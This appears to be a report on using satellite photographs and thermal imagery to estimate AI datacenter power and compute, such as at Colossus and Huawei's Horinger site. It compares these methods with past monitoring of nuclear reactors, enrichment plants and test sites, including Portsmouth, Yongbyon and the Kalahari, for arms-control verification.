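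The same amount of electricity supports more than six times as much computing at Abilene as at Zhangbei. The reason for that difference isn't visible in photographs, so Epoch AI usually infers which chips a site uses from who owns it and when it opened. It keeps separate estimates of which companies have bought which chips, and normally assumes that companies install chips about three months after buying them. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses B200s, and that a Google site from early 2026 uses a mix of two generations of Google's own chips.

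This method can become circular. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips xAI owns comes partly from its study of xAI's datacenters, so it can't use that estimate to work out what those datacenters contain. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its ownership data for this purpose.

### How wrong the estimates can be

Based on manufacturers' specifications alone, a cooling unit could remove anywhere from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. Where it had another reference, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, its estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that reference.

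Those results make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted it after comparing it with some of the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. The model's broader margin of error is the factor of 1.4 given earlier, so if it gives 100 megawatts, the true value should be between about 71 and 140 megawatts four times in five. The checks also come from sites where outsiders could learn something about what was inside, and a secret site might have more unusual equipment.

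Combining sources helps in estimating power. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of one building's total facility power, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch considers 147 the most trustworthy. The highest is less than 1.4 times the lowest, which is fairly good agreement for such different methods. The estimates may not all be independent, though, because reports about a datacenter often go back to the same company. The developer, Crusoe, published its own power and chip numbers in 2024.

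Air-quality permits are also useful for estimating a datacenter's power. A US datacenter normally needs one for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list their number and size. Operators used to install enough backup power for the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity was a good measure of the site's power. But the largest AI datacenters increasingly have far less backup than that, so an estimate based on their generators can be much too low.

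The substations at Colossus, the first of two datacenters that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, gave a better estimate. In July 2024 the local utility marked two of them on a Google Earth image, one supplying 8 megawatts and a planned one that would supply 150. A third substation later appeared. The Federation of American Scientists compared it with the 150-megawatt one and found that they were about the same size, which suggested that it would supply a similar amount. The group also found that the utility had announced another 150 megawatts for the site in May 2025. Counting the cooling units gave a wider range for the whole site, roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300.

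Epoch AI initially mistook the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin for cooling towers. Its model for cooling towers gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan because they don't evaporate water. They caught the error only because the estimate was so far off. A 50% overestimate might have looked reasonable and stayed in the database.

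The model doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard datacenter can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI has to estimate its power in other ways. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. That seems likely, but an owner who wanted to avoid attention might accept the extra cost.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

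At Colossus, outsiders used images to challenge what officials had told the public. xAI announced the project in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines to supply electricity that the grid couldn't yet provide. Residents noticed the turbines first. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that litigates environmental cases, asked the county health department for the turbines' permits and learned that the department had none on file.

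The group then had a photographer fly over the site, and the pictures it published on April 9, 2025 show 35 turbines. They were easy to count because each has a round exhaust stack and a square air filter visible from above, and xAI had arranged them in rows. Their combined capacity was 422 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. The datacenter's reported capacity at the time was 150 megawatts, so the turbines' capacity alone would have been a poor estimate of the computers' power use.

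xAI may not have had a permit for any of the 35 turbines in the law center's images when they were photographed. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates xAI's application for 15 turbines to January 2025 and the permit to July 2, after the photographer's count. Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines* also compared the 35 turbines with the number xAI had applied for. However, the images are often cited as showing 35 turbines where permits covered 15. Data Center Dynamics reported it that way, and the Federation of American Scientists gives a similar account.

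The count did not show how many turbines were running. Memphis's mayor claimed that only 15 were, and the law center responded with thermal images from a second flight that showed more than 30 running. County officials said the turbines didn't need a permit, despite a longstanding federal policy that they did, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a revised rule that even temporary turbines need a permit.

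The publicity seems to have had an effect. After the group threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12 turbines. This count was easier to interpret than the first because by then xAI had a permit for 15 to compare it with.

The Federation thinks analysts could also have counted the original 35 with satellite images, which is plausible because commercial satellite images show much smaller objects. But the people who first raised the alarm lived nearby and could request public records and threaten to sue. Outsiders studying a datacenter in a more closed country would lack most of these advantages.

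### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn about a datacenter without US-style permits. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, using satellite images and public sources. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and villages were removed to make room for the datacenters. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, so it was easier than usual to work out whose chips are inside.

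The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the south and west zones, the roofs of the finished buildings are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the north zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and the one next to it had no visible cooling equipment. Nothing had changed there in at least six months, so the builders probably weren't just waiting to install more. Modern AI servers tend to use over ten times the industry average power for the same space, and Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

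At Horinger, two kinds of hall looked the same except for the amount of cooling. This is useful evidence against the claim in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI datacenters from others. It is reasonable to infer from the cooling which halls are for AI, but no outsider has confirmed this by going inside.

Cottier and Bye used the model to estimate 286 megawatts of IT power from the cooling equipment on the four finished AI buildings. They found signs that three of the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored fringes because the satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, and the blades moved in between. For the fourth building, they relied on a local government notice that the owner had filed completion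 papers around September 23, 2026, and they allowed three more months for installing servers.

The site's page in the database lists much less power, 170 megawatts for the three running buildings and 216 once the fourth opens. The figures are lower mainly because Epoch AI assumes the buildings are only partly full. It multiplies the 286-megawatt capacity by about 76 percent, which gives about 217. That percentage is the reported average share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, which has many datacenters. If Huawei has filled its own AI halls completely, the site has almost a third more computing than the estimate.

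To convert power into a chip count, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They also checked that Huawei had made enough chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have needed around 11 percent of them.

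The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, compared with a factor of 1.4 for the cooling model, because uncertainty about the chips adds to uncertainty about the power. The main conclusion still holds, because Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis datacenter, and even the upper bound would be only about 13 percent. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the early December figure lowers the share to between 5 and 6 percent.

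### The objection from Heim and Pilz

The Federation of American Scientists argues that satellite images are valuable for broad estimates of a datacenter's capacity and for checking visible construction against what companies announce, though they can't show chips or other indoor equipment. For example, the steel frame of a datacenter at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates was unfinished when its builder announced that it was complete. The Federation was responding to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that such images have limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to determine from them the number of chips, their type or the power they consume.

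Part of the objection is now outdated. Epoch AI estimates power from photographs with useful accuracy at most of the sites it can check, although Omaha and Fairwater show how the method can go wrong. Heim and Pilz were right about chips. Zhangbei and Horinger have the same IT power in Epoch AI's data, but their computing capacity differs by a factor of 2.5, which the researchers learned from trade and company information. Epoch AI's results depend on combining such information with photographs, so they do not refute the claim that photographs alone are insufficient.

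The gap would be larger at a site whose owner was trying to hide it. If analysts found a datacenter whose owner they didn't know and estimated its IT power at 100 megawatts from its cooling units, the true power would probably be between 71 and 140 megawatts. Its chips might be as weak as those at Zhangbei or as good as those at Abilene. Combining these extremes gives a computing capacity of about 14,000 to more than 170,000 H100-equivalents.

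That range is too wide to compare two countries' capacity, but it could still help enforce a limit. If an agreement banned undeclared sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, even the lowest estimate would be high enough to justify further questions. Inspectors could also assume the best chips available and treat the result as a maximum, provided the building had no hidden cooling.

Images taken before the roof goes on show more of the inside of a hall. They can show how the foundations are laid out for rows of racks, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests estimating capacity from those rows. Krawec used an older image of the Chinese reactor in much the same way. Such an image shows how many racks would fit, but not which chips they will hold, because the owner can still choose those later.

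### Who uses the site, and for what

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from large cloud companies, often under secret contracts, and images seldom help identify who is using a datacenter. Epoch AI's entry for Omaha lists Google as the owner of the chips but Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another large site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power, where the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

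Descriptions of what the chips are doing come mostly from the companies. VNET has described its Ulanqab campus as oriented toward large language models and said that it handles training requests. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which covers almost everything an AI datacenter does. Neither description shows how the operator divides the chips between training and running models, and that division can change from week to week without any construction visible in satellite images.

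## Heat seen from orbit: reactors, enrichment plants and datacenters

Analysts can count a datacenter's cooling units in a photograph to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and a thermal image can show whether they are removing any. Nuclear analysts have looked for heat in thermal images since at least the 1980s, because reactors and gaseous diffusion plants produce so much that their owners have to release it into a river, a lake or the air. But thermal images are much coarser than photographs, and wind, sun and haze can change the measurements.

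### From radiation to temperature

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces emit more. Anything cooler than boiling water emits mostly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). Air lets through much of the radiation between about 8 and 14 micrometers, so thermal sensors work in that range. These wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, notes that a thermal camera would therefore need an opening 20 times wider to match the sharpness of an ordinary camera in the same orbit. Landsat-5, an American satellite launched in 1984, had 30-meter pixels for visible light and 120-meter pixels for heat.

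The sensor measures radiance, the power that reaches it from a given area, in a given direction and band of wavelengths. Landsat-5 stored each pixel's radiance as a whole number from 0 to 255, which analysts convert into a temperature in two steps. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, gives the formulas, where DN is the stored number:

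L = 0.1238 + 0.00561 × DN

T = 1260.56 / ln(60.776 / L + 1)

L is the radiance in milliwatts per square centimeter per steradian per micrometer, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A stored value of 100 gives a radiance of 0.685 and a temperature of 280.3 kelvins, or about 7 °C. A value of 110 gives about 12 °C. Each step in the stored value is therefore about half a degree, and the sensor can't record smaller differences.

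The formulas treat the surface as a perfect emitter, but real surfaces emit only a fraction as much, called the emissivity. Bernstein assumed 0.9 for a gravel roof, based on published values for concrete, rock and brick. A 5 percent error in that number would shift the calculated roof temperature by two or three degrees. Moisture in the air also distorts the reading, but about equally for a building and the field next to it, so analysts rely mainly on the temperature difference between a building and its surroundings.

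Large pixels dilute the heat of small objects. A 120-meter pixel gives one average for 1.44 hectares, so if a warm roof fills half of it, the pixel shows only about half the temperature difference between the roof and the ground. Zhang expresses the detection limit as area multiplied by temperature difference, which for Landsat-5 had to be at least 7,000 to 14,000 m²·°C. At Capenhurst, a British diffusion plant, each cooling tower had an opening of about 80 square meters and released vapor about 10 °C warmer than the air, which comes to only 800. But five towers could fit in one pixel, and if their vapor spread to four times the area of the openings, the total would be 16,000, which the sensor would probably detect.

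Weather can matter as much as resolution. Bernstein calculated that a steady wind of 15 miles an hour (6.7 meters a second) could cool a hot industrial roof by about 15 °C, and that sunlight could warm it by 10 to 15 °C. Images taken at night avoid solar heating, but buildings are harder to make out in them. Thick cloud blocks the thermal radiation day and night.

### Cooling plumes and warm water

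The early research on nuclear sites was meant to help verify a proposed treaty banning the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The nuclear powers would have had to show that their old production plants stayed shut without giving inspectors free access to sensitive sites. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, asked whether commercial satellites could do some of this checking.

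An operating reactor has to get rid of its heat, or its fuel melts. Many reactors use cooling towers, which give off white plumes of water droplets visible in ordinary photographs. Zhang and von Hippel tested this on declassified pictures from Corona, an American spy satellite program, because they were about as sharp as the one-meter commercial images then becoming available. A picture of the Siberian site Tomsk-7 from September 1971 clearly shows vapor above the cooling towers of two plutonium reactors. The tower openings were about 30 meters wide.

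Zhang estimates that a reactor needs more than a month to make a useful concentration of weapons-grade plutonium in its fuel, and a satellite that returns every few days would have several chances to photograph the plume in that time.

Some reactors release their heat into water instead, and thermal images are most useful for these. Releasing 1,000 megawatts of heat takes a cooling pond of about two to eight square kilometers, or well over a hundred Landsat-5 pixels. At Chernobyl, warm water from the four reactors normally spread over more than ten square kilometers of a shared pond. Landsat-5 images taken after the 1986 accident showed that the flow had stopped, which meant that all four reactors were shut down.

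Warm water does not show what a reactor is making. Bhupendra Jasani and Alan Blackburn studied two thermal images of the lake that cooled the reactors at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals. In 1987 a plume in the lake was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the water. In 1993 the plume was larger and up to 15 °C warmer, although according to Zhang the last of the site's plutonium production reactors had closed in 1990. The heat probably came from other reactors there.

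The method also missed a running reactor. A project at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared Landsat images of a 60-megawatt research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York City, from a day when it was operating and a day when it was not, and found no convincing sign of its heat. The reactor's cooling towers may explain the failure. By Zhang's figures, a wet tower that warms air from 20 to 30 °C uses 28 kilojoules to evaporate water for every 10 it uses to heat the air, so nearly three-quarters of the heat does not raise the air's temperature.

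Estimating how much power a site produces is harder than telling whether it is on. The heat that cooling water carries away equals its flow times its rise in temperature times its heat capacity, 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. A plant that releases 100 megawatts into water and warms it by 10 °C must pump about 2.4 tonnes a second. *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project*, an account of an American research satellite, explains that analysts can work out a plant's energy output if they measure both flow and temperature before the water mixes with a lake. An image can supply the temperature, but analysts usually have to get the flow from another source. *Application of Landsat Thematic Mapper data for coastal thermal plume analysis* compared Landsat temperature readings off the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California with simultaneous measurements in the water.

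With cooling towers, the weather is another unknown. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports six field studies at a nuclear plant in Georgia. Computer simulations matched the real plumes well when the plumes were large and the weather was known and steady, but less well when the plumes were small or the wind was gusty. The researchers also had the plant's power records, which an outsider watching a secret reactor wouldn't have.

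### Hot roofs at Portsmouth

Bernstein, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, tested the method on the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, which made weapons-grade uranium by gaseous diffusion until November 1992 and reactor fuel after that. At full capacity the plant drew 2,260 megawatts, more than any datacenter operating today. Its enrichment machinery stood in three buildings with roofs of 11 to 13 hectares each.

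Most of the heat left through cooling towers, but the halls themselves had to stay hot, because the uranium gas would otherwise condense or freeze. Bernstein assumed a temperature of 60 °C under the ceiling and worked out how warm the roof would get. In steady conditions, the heat that passes up through the roof equals the heat that the roof loses to the air and by radiation:

K (T_in − T_roof) / d = C (T_roof − T_air) + εσ (T_roof⁴ − T_air⁴)

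K is how well the roof conducts heat (0.5 watts per meter per degree), d is its thickness (0.1 meters), C is the rate of heat loss to still air (10 watts per square meter per degree), ε is the emissivity and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. The temperatures in the last term are in kelvins. When the outside temperature is 4 °C, the calculated roof temperature is 18 °C. About 210 watts then pass through each square meter of roof, about 3.5 percent of the 6,000 watts per square meter that the plant used.

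The roof should be 10 to 15 °C warmer than the air for most of the year, and 5 or 6 °C warmer on the hottest days. Both differences are larger than the few degrees that Bernstein's images could resolve.

An archive search found about 200 Landsat images of the plant from 1988 to 1998. Around 50 remained after Bernstein removed those with more than 20 percent cloud, corrupted data or no preview, or about five a year. Bernstein considered five to ten clear images a year enough, because restarting part of a diffusion plant takes months. The study analyzed two of them in detail. This table gives the roof temperatures above the average of the surrounding scene, in degrees Celsius:

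| Building | February 16, 1991 (weapons-grade) | March 12, 1994 (reactor fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| 330 | 11.6 | 19.7 |
| 326 | 11.1 | 17.7 |

All three roofs stand out clearly in both images. The 1991 figures are lower mostly because it was windy that day, while there was almost no wind in the 1994 image.

By 1994 the operators had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the machinery in building 326, and its roof had gone from 0.6 °C cooler than building 333's to 4 °C cooler. Some relative cooling was expected, but Bernstein warned that pixel averaging could account for about two degrees of the gap, and that uneven wind or a change in the roof surface might explain more. The study therefore doesn't prove that analysts could spot the closure of one building. It also had no image of the plant fully shut down. Even an empty building warms up in the sun, because it can't pass heat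 into the ground as the soil around it does.

Heat was harder to detect at a smaller plant, China's diffusion plant at Lanzhou. Zhang found no clear warmth on its roof in a Landsat-5 image from February 1989. The building was only about 60 meters wide, half the width of a pixel, so the plant may have been off that day, or it may have been running without the sensor picking up its heat.

In a companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) concluded that outsiders can tell whether a large diffusion plant is running if its owner makes no significant effort to hide it. Bernstein was more cautious and recommended using thermal images to prompt inspections or make them less frequent, but not to replace them.

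Landsat-5 could not detect the heat from centrifuge plants. For the same amount of enrichment, they use about a tenth of the electricity and a tenth of the roof area of gaseous diffusion plants, so a plant filled at most one Landsat-5 pixel. Bernstein wanted about ten pixels on a building before trusting the result. Zhang and von Hippel estimated that detecting a warm centrifuge roof would require 20-meter pixels and an accuracy of 0.1 °C.

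The small plant described at the start gives off 200 kilowatts over 500 square meters, or about 400 watts per square meter. That is close to the 330 watts per square meter of morning sunlight that Bernstein assumed on the Portsmouth roof, but ventilation would carry away much of the plant's heat. The newest commercial thermal images have 3.5-meter pixels, about 40 of which would cover the building, so resolution is no longer the obstacle. The roof would still be barely warmer than that of any heated workshop, and a hall inside a mountain has no exposed roof to measure.

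### The reactors at Yongbyon

North Korea's Yongbyon complex is a better test of these methods than Portsmouth because no inspectors are there to confirm the findings. The two reactors relevant here draw cooling water from the Kuryong River and return it downstream. The older one, nominally rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, gives off about 25 megawatts of heat and can make up to 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. The newer one, the Experimental Light Water Reactor, is designed to produce 100 megawatts of heat. Construction began in 2010 and the reactor looked complete from outside by 2013, but for a decade there was no good evidence that it had run.

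The amount of plutonium a reactor produces depends on how much heat it generates, so heat is worth tracking. David Albright assumes that the new reactor produces about 0.85 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. If it runs at its full 100 megawatts three-quarters of the time and a tenth of the output is lost, it yields about 21 kilograms a year (100 × 365 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.9 grams). Albright's rounded figure is 20 kilograms, and Siegfried Hecker estimated 10 to 15.

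Satellite images from 2022 occasionally showed water leaving the outlet of North Korea's new reactor, which looked like tests of the cooling system. In *North Korea’s ELWR Now Appears Operating*, Lewis and Schmerler collected 58 images from October 10 to December 21, 2023. All show water coming out, most of it from a second, larger outlet that had not been in steady use, and some also show steam above the water. They concluded that the reactor was probably running, though in places they wrote only "possibly".

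Steady flow suggests that a reactor is operating, but operators also circulate water while testing a new one. Warm discharge is stronger evidence. On December 21 the IAEA (2023) reported that the discharge was warm and that this indicated the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself. The agency added that it couldn't confirm the reactor's status without access.

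38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) compared the two reactors in thermal images taken by the British satellite HotSat-1 in October, November and December 2023. The new reactor's warm-water plume was larger and hotter than the old one's, as its greater design power would suggest. But its dome and turbine hall were much cooler than the old reactor's, and the new reactor's only clear hot spot on land seemed to be its electrical switchyard.

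38 North offered two explanations for the weak signal. The reactor could have been starting up at low power, a phase that typically lasts six months to a year, or the operators could have been testing the plant before startup, using a temporary heater to warm the water and drawing power from the grid through the switchyard. The new reactor also has thick containment, which the old one lacks, but 38 North doubted that this alone could explain such a weak signal. The new reactor may also draw in river water that the old one has already warmed, which would make its heat output look higher than it is.

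*Use case* (2024), by SatVu, the company that owns HotSat-1, describes the same images with less caution and reports thermal activity over both reactors. It adds that the October 28 image showed little heat where a working site would have some, while the November 23 image showed clear heat signals. Lewis and Schmerler reported steady water flow from October 10, so the operators may have pumped cold water for some weeks before the plant began to heat it. But the old reactor had also stopped briefly in October, which could explain part of the change.

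A group of Stanford faculty and students also evaluated HotSat-1's images, combining them with photographs and other open sources. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that they found a previously dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". Because this finding uses images from the same satellite, it adds less than a separate measurement would. HotSat-1 failed soon afterward, so it could not show whether the dome grew warmer.

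The reactor's start-up has taken much longer than a year. In January 2025, 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) described it as apparently still in start-up testing. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* found no water leaving its outlet on November 3, 2025, and inferred that it hadn't entered full operation. Images from December 2025 and March 2026 again show discharge near both reactors. Daily NK's *Satellite imagery shows Yongbyon nuclear complex in active modernization phase* considers this consistent with either normal operation or test runs.

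In April 2026 the IAEA's Rafael Grossi told reporters in Seoul that activity at the light-water reactor had increased, according to The Express Tribune. The reactor was therefore probably running at least some of the time by spring 2026, but no public evidence shows that it has reached full power.

The old reactor is easier to monitor. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports that the reactor began its seventh operating cycle in mid-October 2024, and shows hot water and steam there in December 2025. RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reports that the analyst Jacob Bogle found the discharge continuing from January to April 2026.

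The reactor's building, however, has gone cold in thermal images. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, by the remote-sensing specialist Bruce Songhak Chung, puts the building's surface at −5 to −6 °C on December 21, 2025, while the river beside it was at 0 to −1 °C. North Korea had renovated the outside of the building that summer. Chung thinks new insulation is the most likely cause and says it is unclear whether the purpose was to save heat or to hide it from satellites. The figures come from Landsat-9, whose thermal pixels are about 100 meters wide and include the ground around the building. Still, the warm water showed that the reactor was on, while an analyst who looked only at the building could have concluded that it was off.

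### How the loads compare

According to Bernstein, a diffusion plant needs 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. One bomb's worth of enrichment, about 5,000 SWU, would therefore take 12 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady load of about 1.4 megawatts for a year. Centrifuges would need a tenth of that, or about 140 kilowatts. The small plant described earlier would draw about 200 kilowatts because its machines are less efficient.

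| Facility | Steady load (MW) |
|---|---|
| One bomb a year, by centrifuge | 0.14 to 0.2 |
| One bomb a year, by diffusion | 1.4 |
| Yongbyon's older reactor | 25 (heat) |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, highest estimated capacity | 86 |
| Yongbyon's light-water reactor, by design | 100 (heat) |
| Huawei Horinger datacenter | 170 (IT power) |
| Colossus 2 datacenter | 1,246 (IT power) |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | 2,260 |

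A 100-megawatt datacenter uses about 70 times as much power as gaseous diffusion needs to enrich uranium for one bomb a year, and at least 500 times as much as centrifuges need. The diffusion figure is a little artificial, because reaching weapons grade takes about 4,000 stages in a row and nobody would build them all for one bomb a year. Real diffusion plants were closer to datacenters in power use. At its largest, the Lanzhou plant could have enriched enough uranium for 60 bombs a year.

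Large datacenters, like the sites whose heat satellites could already detect in the 1980s and 1990s, give off enough heat to be detected from orbit, but the heat comes out in different places. A diffusion hall had a hot roof because the hall itself was hot, whereas a datacenter's cooling system moves the heat outdoors, so the warm spots are mostly the chillers and cooling towers.

A chiller the size of a 40-foot shipping container covers about 30 square meters. If the tops of such chillers were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, Zhang's threshold implies that Landsat-5 would have needed roughly 23 to 47 of them in one pixel to detect the heat. A big site could have that many close together, so coarse images might show that it had started up, but not which hall the heat came from. One pixel of the new 3.5-meter images covers about 12 square meters, less than half the area of one chiller.

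### Datacenters in thermal images

The most detailed public claims about such images come from the company that sells them. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) presents a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which the company calls one of the largest in the United States. SatVu says the heat from individual transformers, chillers and other equipment shows which parts of the site are active. It recommends the images to investors who want to know when a datacenter starts up, and says the signs can appear days or weeks before a public announcement.

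The basic claim is believable, since a transformer under load and a working chiller get warm, and 3.5-meter pixels are small enough to tell neighboring units apart. But SatVu does not compare the image with the mine's electricity records, so there is no way to tell from it how often the method would mistake an idle unit for a busy one. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade press article on the release, attributes every claim in it to the company.

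Neither account gives the date of the Rockdale image, which may be from HotSat-1's few working months in 2023. Haze made the heat hard to make out in a November 17, 2023 image from SatVu's Yongbyon series, although the company advertises round-the-clock monitoring "regardless of weather". Lagonsin's figure of up to 20 passes a day depends on a group of satellites that the company has yet to build.

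There is less independent evidence that datacenters can be detected by their heat from orbit. The Stanford group worked on nuclear sites, not datacenters. The thermal pictures of the gas turbines at Colossus were taken from an aircraft, and turbine exhaust is far hotter than the air from a chiller. Epoch AI comes closest to a working method for datacenters. It occasionally uses thermal images to date the start of a building, but only at sites that other evidence has already located.

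Analysts could use good thermal images to test some of the assumptions behind power estimates, such as Epoch AI's assumption that the halls at Horinger were about 76 percent full. Images of the same roofs on several nights would show whether whole rows of chillers stayed cold. The warmth of a roof would not translate directly into megawatts, because an operator can run every chiller at half speed or keep some as spares, and a site with cooling towers releases most of its heat as vapor.

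Rockdale also shows that heat alone can't distinguish a Bitcoin mine from an AI datacenter. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that are no good for training AI models, but their transformers and cooling fans warm up just like those of an AI datacenter. Rows of identical sheds, the owner's name or a company filing would help to tell them apart.

Training and inference are even harder to tell apart because both run on the same chips. Bernstein noted a similar problem at Portsmouth, where thermal images at any resolution would miss a rearrangement of the enrichment stages inside a building, even though it could change what the plant was making. In principle, a long training run might keep a site at a steady temperature for weeks while inference rose and fell with daily demand, and frequent images could show the difference. But an operator can run other work when demand is low, and nobody has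 published a test of this idea using satellite images.

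## Test sites and radioactive traces

Heat from a reactor or datacenter disappears soon after it shuts down, but some nuclear work leaves longer-lasting evidence. Underground weapons tests need shafts or tunnels and shake the ground far away. They can also release radioactive gas, and handling uranium leaves tiny particles on nearby surfaces. Gas and particles can show what people did at a site, which a photograph of its roof seldom can.

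### The Kalahari site, 1977

To test a weapon underground, engineers drill a shaft or dig a tunnel and place the device at the far end. Cables carry measurements to the surface, and the crew fills the hole, a step called stemming, to keep radioactive gas in. An analyst may see a drill rig or a hoisting tower, heaps of excavated rock, a pile of stemming material, cables on the ground and trailers for instruments. A mine can have several of the same features.

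On July 3 and 4, 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) says the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev then wrote to President Jimmy Carter and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa from getting the bomb. The Soviets may not have learned of the site from the satellite alone. Jeffrey Lewis's Arms Control Wonk post *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015) reports that Dieter Gerhardt, a South African officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said he was the source of the information.

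The Americans looked for themselves. Within a week of the letter, Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a State Department memorandum, judged that the site was probably for nuclear testing but expected no further information soon that would settle the matter. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *South Africa* (1977), a report by the American weapons laboratory, followed in September. It describes a steel tower 10 meters high over a hole up to 2 meters wide, with a screen around it, and a drill rig a kilometer away. Analysts saw no instrument trailers, but they did see piles of what were probably supports for a cable. They weighed several explanations:

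| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Underground test site | Remote, drill rig, screened tower over a hole | Holes seemed shallow, no separate hoist |
| Test in the open air | Remote, tower | Tower too short, hole beneath it, no use for a drill rig |
| Dummy test site | Patrol roads and antenna larger than necessary | Constant activity, working drill rig |
| Missile site | Tower could be a launch gantry | No fuel storage or assembly buildings, hole under the tower |
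| Mine | Drill rig, earth movers | No sign of an ore body, unusual security |

The laboratory chose the first explanation but could not rule out a dummy.

It badly misjudged the depth of the holes. Its figures follow a rule of thumb that the depth needed to contain an explosion, in meters, is about 100 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). A typical first test of 20 kilotons therefore needs a hole about 270 meters deep. The analysts counted 31 pieces of casing (the pipe that lines a drilled hole), each 2.5 meters long, and concluded that the second hole was 77.5 meters deep, enough for only half a kiloton. They estimated from the size of the tower that the first hole was at most 150 meters deep.

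IAEA inspectors later measured the shafts at 385 and 216 meters. By the same rule, they could have contained about 57 and 10 kilotons. The mistake was to assume that casing ran the whole length of the hole. A second Livermore report, in 1978, used published geology to work out that the loose ground ended at about 75 meters, with granite below that needed no casing. Its analysts learned more from an order for drilling equipment than from the images. The crew had ordered six cutters for drilling granite and returned one unused. Five cutters at up to 30.5 meters each, plus the first 75 meters, gives a maximum depth of about 227 meters. The analysts estimated that the second shaft was 169 to 227 meters deep, a range that includes the measured 216 meters.

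Eight months after the discovery of the Kalahari test site, the American intelligence memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* still described the agencies as far from certain about what South Africa was doing. The country never exploded a device there, but it went on to build six bombs without a full test, so the absence of a test is poor evidence that a state has no weapon.

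### Pokhran, 1995 and 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's test site in the Thar Desert. Declassified documents edited by Burr (2013) for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, include emails in which analysts puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape from one day to the next, possibly because the satellite had photographed them from a different angle. The American ambassador showed one of the photographs to a senior Indian official and warned against a test, and none took place. The photographs could not show that India's prime minister had allowed the scientists to prepare but had not authorized an explosion.

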